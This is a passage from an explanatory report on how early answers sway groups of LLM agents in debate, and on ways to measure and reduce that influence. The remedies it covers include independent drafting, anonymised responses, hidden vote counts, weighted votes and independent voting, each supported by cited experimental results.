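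The best evidence for showing the answer early would come from a trial that randomly assigned whole committees to see it before or after voting privately. The AI's answers would have to be fixed in advance so that they couldn't shift towards the members' views, as they seem to have done in Everett and colleagues' trial. The researchers would also need to include enough cases that the AI got wrong and report accuracy on them separately. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only about five errors in a hundred cases, too few to show reliably whether committees catch them.

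## How can early influence be measured and reduced?

AI agents can answer the same question many times without remembering earlier attempts, so a developer can test a group of them far more easily than a human committee. The developer can then change one thing about the system and repeat the test to see whether the change reduces early influence.

### A test for early influence

1. Ask each agent every question alone and record its standalone answer.
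2. Run the group on the same questions in two mirrored orders, such as strong-weak-weak and weak-weak-strong, with the same models, prompts and voting rule.
3. Keep the questions on which the two sides' standalone answers differ and both debates end on one of them. For each order, count how often each side prevails.
4. Repeat some runs at the temperature the finished system will use, and check whether the final answer depends on the opening one.

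The first three steps follow Xu and colleagues, who also collected new standalone answers for each personality prompt, because a prompt can change an agent's answer before any debate begins. They ran everything at temperature 0, so their results don't show how much outcomes vary from run to run.

The fourth step fills that gap by comparing runs in which the first speaker happened to open with different answers. Suppose it opens with A in 12 of 20 runs and with B in the other eight. The other agents end on A in 11 of the 12 runs that opened with A, but in only two of the eight that opened with B. Because the question, the agents and the speaking order were the same in every run, the chance variation in the opening probably caused the difference. The count should leave out the first speaker's final answer, which would tend to match its opening even if it had influenced nobody.

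### How many questions the test needs

About 45% of Xu and colleagues' questions were informative in this sense, so a test with 200 questions gives about 90 useful cases. Only the cases in which the winner changes with the order can show an effect of order. McNemar's test, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use in *The Cost of Consensus* to compare debate with working alone, is designed for paired results like these. It calculates

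(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of questions the strong agent wins only when it speaks first, and c the number it wins only when it speaks last. If order has no effect, the result exceeds 3.84 less than about 5% of the time.

If b is 24 and c is 6, the gap is 18 cases out of 90, or 20 percentage points, and the result is 9.6, strong evidence of an order effect. If b is 11 and c is 7, the gap is about 4 points and the result is only 0.5. With 90 cases and similar numbers of changed winners, the test would detect a true gap of 20 points about nine times in ten, but a true gap of 5 points only about one time in eight. Detecting the smaller gap reliably would take roughly 1,400 questions.

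Repeating the same 200 questions gives a better estimate of what the group does on each one, but doesn't show what it would do on other questions.

### Answering before reading

The most direct way to reduce early influence is to have every agent answer before it reads anyone else's answer. In Kaesberg and colleagues' default set-up, one agent drafts a solution and the others respond in turn. The researchers noticed that later agents often just improved the first draft instead of proposing their own ideas. Their alternative, All-Agents Drafting, has each agent write its own solution in the first round, and then the discussion continues as usual.

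They tested it with Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They report an average gain of 3.3 points, although the mean accuracies they list, 58.3% and 62.8%, differ by 4.5. Simple and ranked voting gained the most, while approval voting and majority consensus barely gained. The method adds little computation or time, because every agent writes a message in the first round anyway and the agents can draft in parallel.

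Delaying when agents see each other's later solutions may also help. In Collective Improvement, another method from the same study, agents never converse. They see only the solutions from the previous round, then revise their own. Accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points to 65.7%, but the method works only with voting because the agents can't reach a consensus without conversing.

Kaesberg and colleagues credit these gains to more varied answers. However, prompting agents to be critical produced about as much variety as Collective Improvement but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so independence may matter more than variety. In another variant, agents shared their reasoning but not their final answers, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Hiding only the answers evidently works less well than hiding the whole message, perhaps because, as Batra and colleagues found, reasons can sway agents more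 than bare answers do.

Having agents write independent drafts protects against early influence only in the first round. Agents can still drift towards the majority afterwards, just as people who make their own judgment first can still drift towards an AI's advice.

### Letting only some agents decide alone

When agents each make their own decision in turn, a system can use Banerjee's idea of hiding others' choices from the first few. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls such early deciders guinea pigs.

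The earlier cascade model shows how many guinea pigs might be worth using. Suppose 100 agents each have a signal that is right 70% of the time, and every agent after the guinea pigs follows the guinea pigs' majority.

| Guinea pigs | Accuracy of the other agents | Average accuracy of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 11 | 92% | 90% |
| 19 | 97% | 92% |
| 51 | over 99% | 85% |

Without guinea pigs, the average is about 75%. The best number of guinea pigs here is 19, because each additional one helps the later agents a little but gives up the chance to learn from others. In a group of 20, the best number is seven, which gives an average of 81%.

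This compromise makes sense only if each agent's own decision matters. If the group needs a single answer and all the agents are available at once, they can decide alone and then vote.

### Hiding who wrote what

Agents may also choose an answer because it is labeled as their own or as a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) remove these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate*.

In their model, an agent has a number for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After reading the responses, it adds w(self) to the number for its own previous answer and w(peer) to the number for its peer's. If the two answers differ, the chance of adopting the peer's answer minus the chance of keeping its own is

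[(a(peer) − a(self)) + (w(peer) − w(self))] / total,

where a(peer) and a(self) are the numbers before reading and the total is the sum afterwards. The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects the labels.

For example, if an agent starts with 3 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's, then adds 1 and 4, the numbers become 4 and 6, so it adopts the peer's answer 60% of the time. Without labels, it has no basis for weighting the two responses differently. If it adds 2.5 to each, the numbers become 5.5 and 4.5, and it adopts the peer's answer 45% of the time.

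Choi and colleagues tested five open models on four benchmarks. Each group had five copies of one model, and each agent read one peer's response. An agent and its peer are interchangeable copies, so without labels the agent should side with its peer about as often as with itself.

| Model and task | Adopts peer's answer: labelled | Adopts peer's answer: unlabelled | Keeps own answer: labelled | Keeps own answer: unlabelled |
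|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 80% | 51% | 19% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence completion | 75% | 48% | 24% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, school mathematics | 57% | 53% | 38% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 23% | 30% | 54% | 46% |

The labels favoured the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Removing them also made some agents better at judging which answer to keep. Without the labels, Qwen2.5-32B agents answering the medical questions dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but made the opposite switch only 15% less often. The groups' accuracy still stayed largely the same, and Choi and colleagues prove that their model gives no general reason to expect a gain.

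The labels may not explain the whole change. The standard prompt puts the agent's own response first and asks it to consider the other agents' opinions, while the anonymised prompt shuffles all the responses and asks the agent to consider them together. Batra and colleagues' label swaps showed the opposite bias, towards the agent's own label. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so the prompt's layout or instructions may well determine the direction of the bias. A developer should test the prompt they plan to use before assuming that anonymity will reduce conformity.

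Anonymity also removes useful information when some agents are more reliable than others. Choi and colleagues tested for this loss by giving agents the roles of doctor and general assistant on medical questions. Removing the labels reduced conformity to both by a third. But the two roles were about equally accurate, at around 80%, so the experiment couldn't show what a group loses when it can no longer recognise a real expert.

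### Hiding the count

Even when names are removed from responses, agents can still see which answer the majority supports. To limit this, a system can hide how many agents support each answer or show each agent only a few responses.

The evidence that showing agents fewer peer answers reduces early influence is indirect. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a larger majority made models conform more. Hussain and Nielbo found that one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of models' correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and four overturned 22.8%. On SimpleQA, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%. But in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the most common peer answer almost as often when it saw two peers (69.4%) as when it saw nine (73.4%). Most of the pressure to conform may come from the first few peers.

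A count of agents' answers is good evidence when the answers are independent. If three agents that are each right 70% of the time agree without consulting each other, their answer is about 93% likely to be right on a balanced yes-or-no question. If two of them copied the third, the probability is only 70%. A sensible compromise is to hide the totals until every agent has answered, then reveal those first-round totals, which contain no copying.

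### Rotating the order and weighting the votes

Rotating the speaking order gives each agent a turn at going first, but every debate still has a first speaker. As a rough estimate from Xu and colleagues' results, if a team alternated between putting the strong agent first and last, that agent would win about 69% of disagreements and the group would be right 67.6% of the time. That is better than always putting the strong agent last (66.4%) but worse than always putting it first (68.8%). Rotation is therefore most useful when nobody knows which agent is strongest.

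Running every question in both orders takes twice as much computation but shows which answers depend on the order. The system can send those questions to another model or a person instead of choosing between the two results.

Another option is to give early votes less weight, as Linn and colleagues suggest for large groups. For independent votes on a balanced yes-or-no question, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that the agent casting it is right. Suppose two early agents are each right 60% of the time and a late one is right 80% of the time. Their weights are 0.41, 0.41 and 1.39, so the late agent outweighs the two early agents combined. The group is then right 80% of the time, compared with 74% under an ordinary majority vote.

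Weighting votes may not change the result when the difference in accuracy is smaller. If the early agents were right 70% of the time, their combined weight would exceed the late agent's, and the result would always match the ordinary majority. The weights also have to come from questions with known answers, and using them assumes that the late agent didn't copy. Discounting every early vote would do harm in a system where agents finish early because they have better evidence.

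### Why resistance has a price

Developers can also keep the protocol unchanged and tell agents to resist pressure, as the low-agreeableness prompts did. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) refines agents' prompts during the debate to stop them from simply reinforcing each other's responses, and reports higher accuracy than other single-agent and multi-agent methods on six reasoning benchmarks. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether the agents became more selective about when to change their answers or just harder to persuade, a difference that matters in a group that relies on its members to correct each other.

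Hussain and Nielbo measure resistance and receptivity to peer influence separately. They had 23 open models answer questions alone, then again after reading that several peers all disagreed with them. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it adopts its peers' right answer when its own was wrong. Without any intervention, average resistance on MMLU was 74.9% and receptivity 59.6%.

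Five methods required an immediate answer. On MMLU, all five raised average resistance but lowered receptivity, by 1.1 to 2.5 points for each point of resistance gained. One of them, Anchored Reconsideration, used an instruction to favour neither the model's own answer nor the majority's and to judge on the merits. It had the same trade-off, because an instruction gives a model no new way to tell right peers from wrong ones.

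| Method and questions | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, MMLU | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration, MMLU | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first, MMLU subjects where answers can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reasoning first, MMLU subjects that rely on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| Reasoning first, GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| Reasoning first, SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

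Reasoning improved both measures only in subjects where a model could work out the answer for itself, such as mathematics and the physical sciences. The size of the gain in receptivity in those subjects is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo also sorted the subjects into these two groups after seeing the overall pattern, though an independent rater who knew only their criterion agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. Hussain and Nielbo expect that search or other tools could help on questions where reasoning doesn't, but they haven't tested this.

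Whether resistance helps overall depends on the agent's peers. With Reflection, the gain outweighs the loss only if cases where the agent is right and its peers are wrong are about twice as common as the reverse. A strong agent among weak ones may meet this condition, but a weak agent among strong ones probably won't. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that making the strong agent less agreeable raised the group's accuracy, while making the weak agents less agreeable lowered it.

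Appointing a dissenter doesn't reliably reduce conformity. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, one correct dissenter among the peers reduced conformity to the wrong answer by 7.5 points on MMLU, but a dissenter with a different wrong answer made little difference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites a study in which a single correct ally made most models conform more on multiple-choice questions.

### When to drop the exchange

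If reading each other's answers does more harm than good, the agents can work alone and vote at the end. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared this approach with debate, using teams of ten copies of one small model. In each of two debate rounds, every agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning, then revised its own answer. Agents working alone also revised their answers twice, but without seeing the others'. Under both approaches, the teams then voted.

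| Task and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: working alone | Tokens per problem: debate | Tokens per problem: working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Hard MMLU subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
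| Hard MMLU subjects, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Hard MMLU subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate was less accurate in all six comparisons, though not significantly so for Llama, and it used at least two to three times as many tokens. Longer prompts don't seem to fully explain the lower accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B read other agents' reasoning about unrelated mathematics problems, the team was right 63.2% of the time, more often than when it read their reasoning about the problem at hand.

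The size of the loss is less certain than it appears in the table. Five of the six comparisons used only 100 problems, and the published margins of error were calculated as if the three runs of each problem were separate problems. The limit of 350 tokens per response may also have contributed to Ministral's sharp drop in mathematics. The researchers raised this limit for the MMLU questions because many responses, especially Ministral's, didn't follow the required format.

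These teams had little to gain from discussion because all ten agents were copies of one model with the same information. Discussion can help more when agents know different things. If one agent has read a contract and another has read the company's accounts, a vote can't combine what they know, so one has to tell the other. Groups of different models may also catch more of each other's errors. The mixed teams in Xu and colleagues' study outperformed their strongest member working alone, but a fairer comparison would let that member use as many tokens as the team used to revise its own answer.

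### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Why an early answer prevails | Remedy | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others read it before forming a view | All agents draft first | Gain of 3 to 5 points with one small model on one benchmark | Agents may still follow the majority later |
| One agent always speaks first | Rotate the order, or run both orders | Estimate from mirrored debates | Wastes a known strong agent's advantage, or doubles the cost |
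| Later agents copy and reveal nothing new | Let some agents decide unseen | Calculation for ideal agents | Those agents can't learn from others |
| Agents favour a response because of its label | Remove the labels | Less conformity in most tests, accuracy largely unchanged | Hides real expertise |
| Agents follow a visible majority | Hide totals until all have answered | Indirect | Delays useful evidence |
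| The early agent needed less evidence | Raise its threshold or reduce its vote's weight | Calculation for ideal agents | Needs questions with known answers |
| Agents share a bias or an error | Mix models, or check against an outside source | Simulations and experiments | Fails if the models or sources share the error |
| Later agents can't check the answer | Give them a tool, or have them work out the answer first | Reasoning helps where models can derive the answer | More computation |
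| The vote stops too soon | Wait until the remaining votes can't change the result | Exact if votes are final | More votes to collect |
| The early agent has better evidence | Let it go first and share that evidence | Models and some animal studies | The others must be able to tell that its evidence is better |
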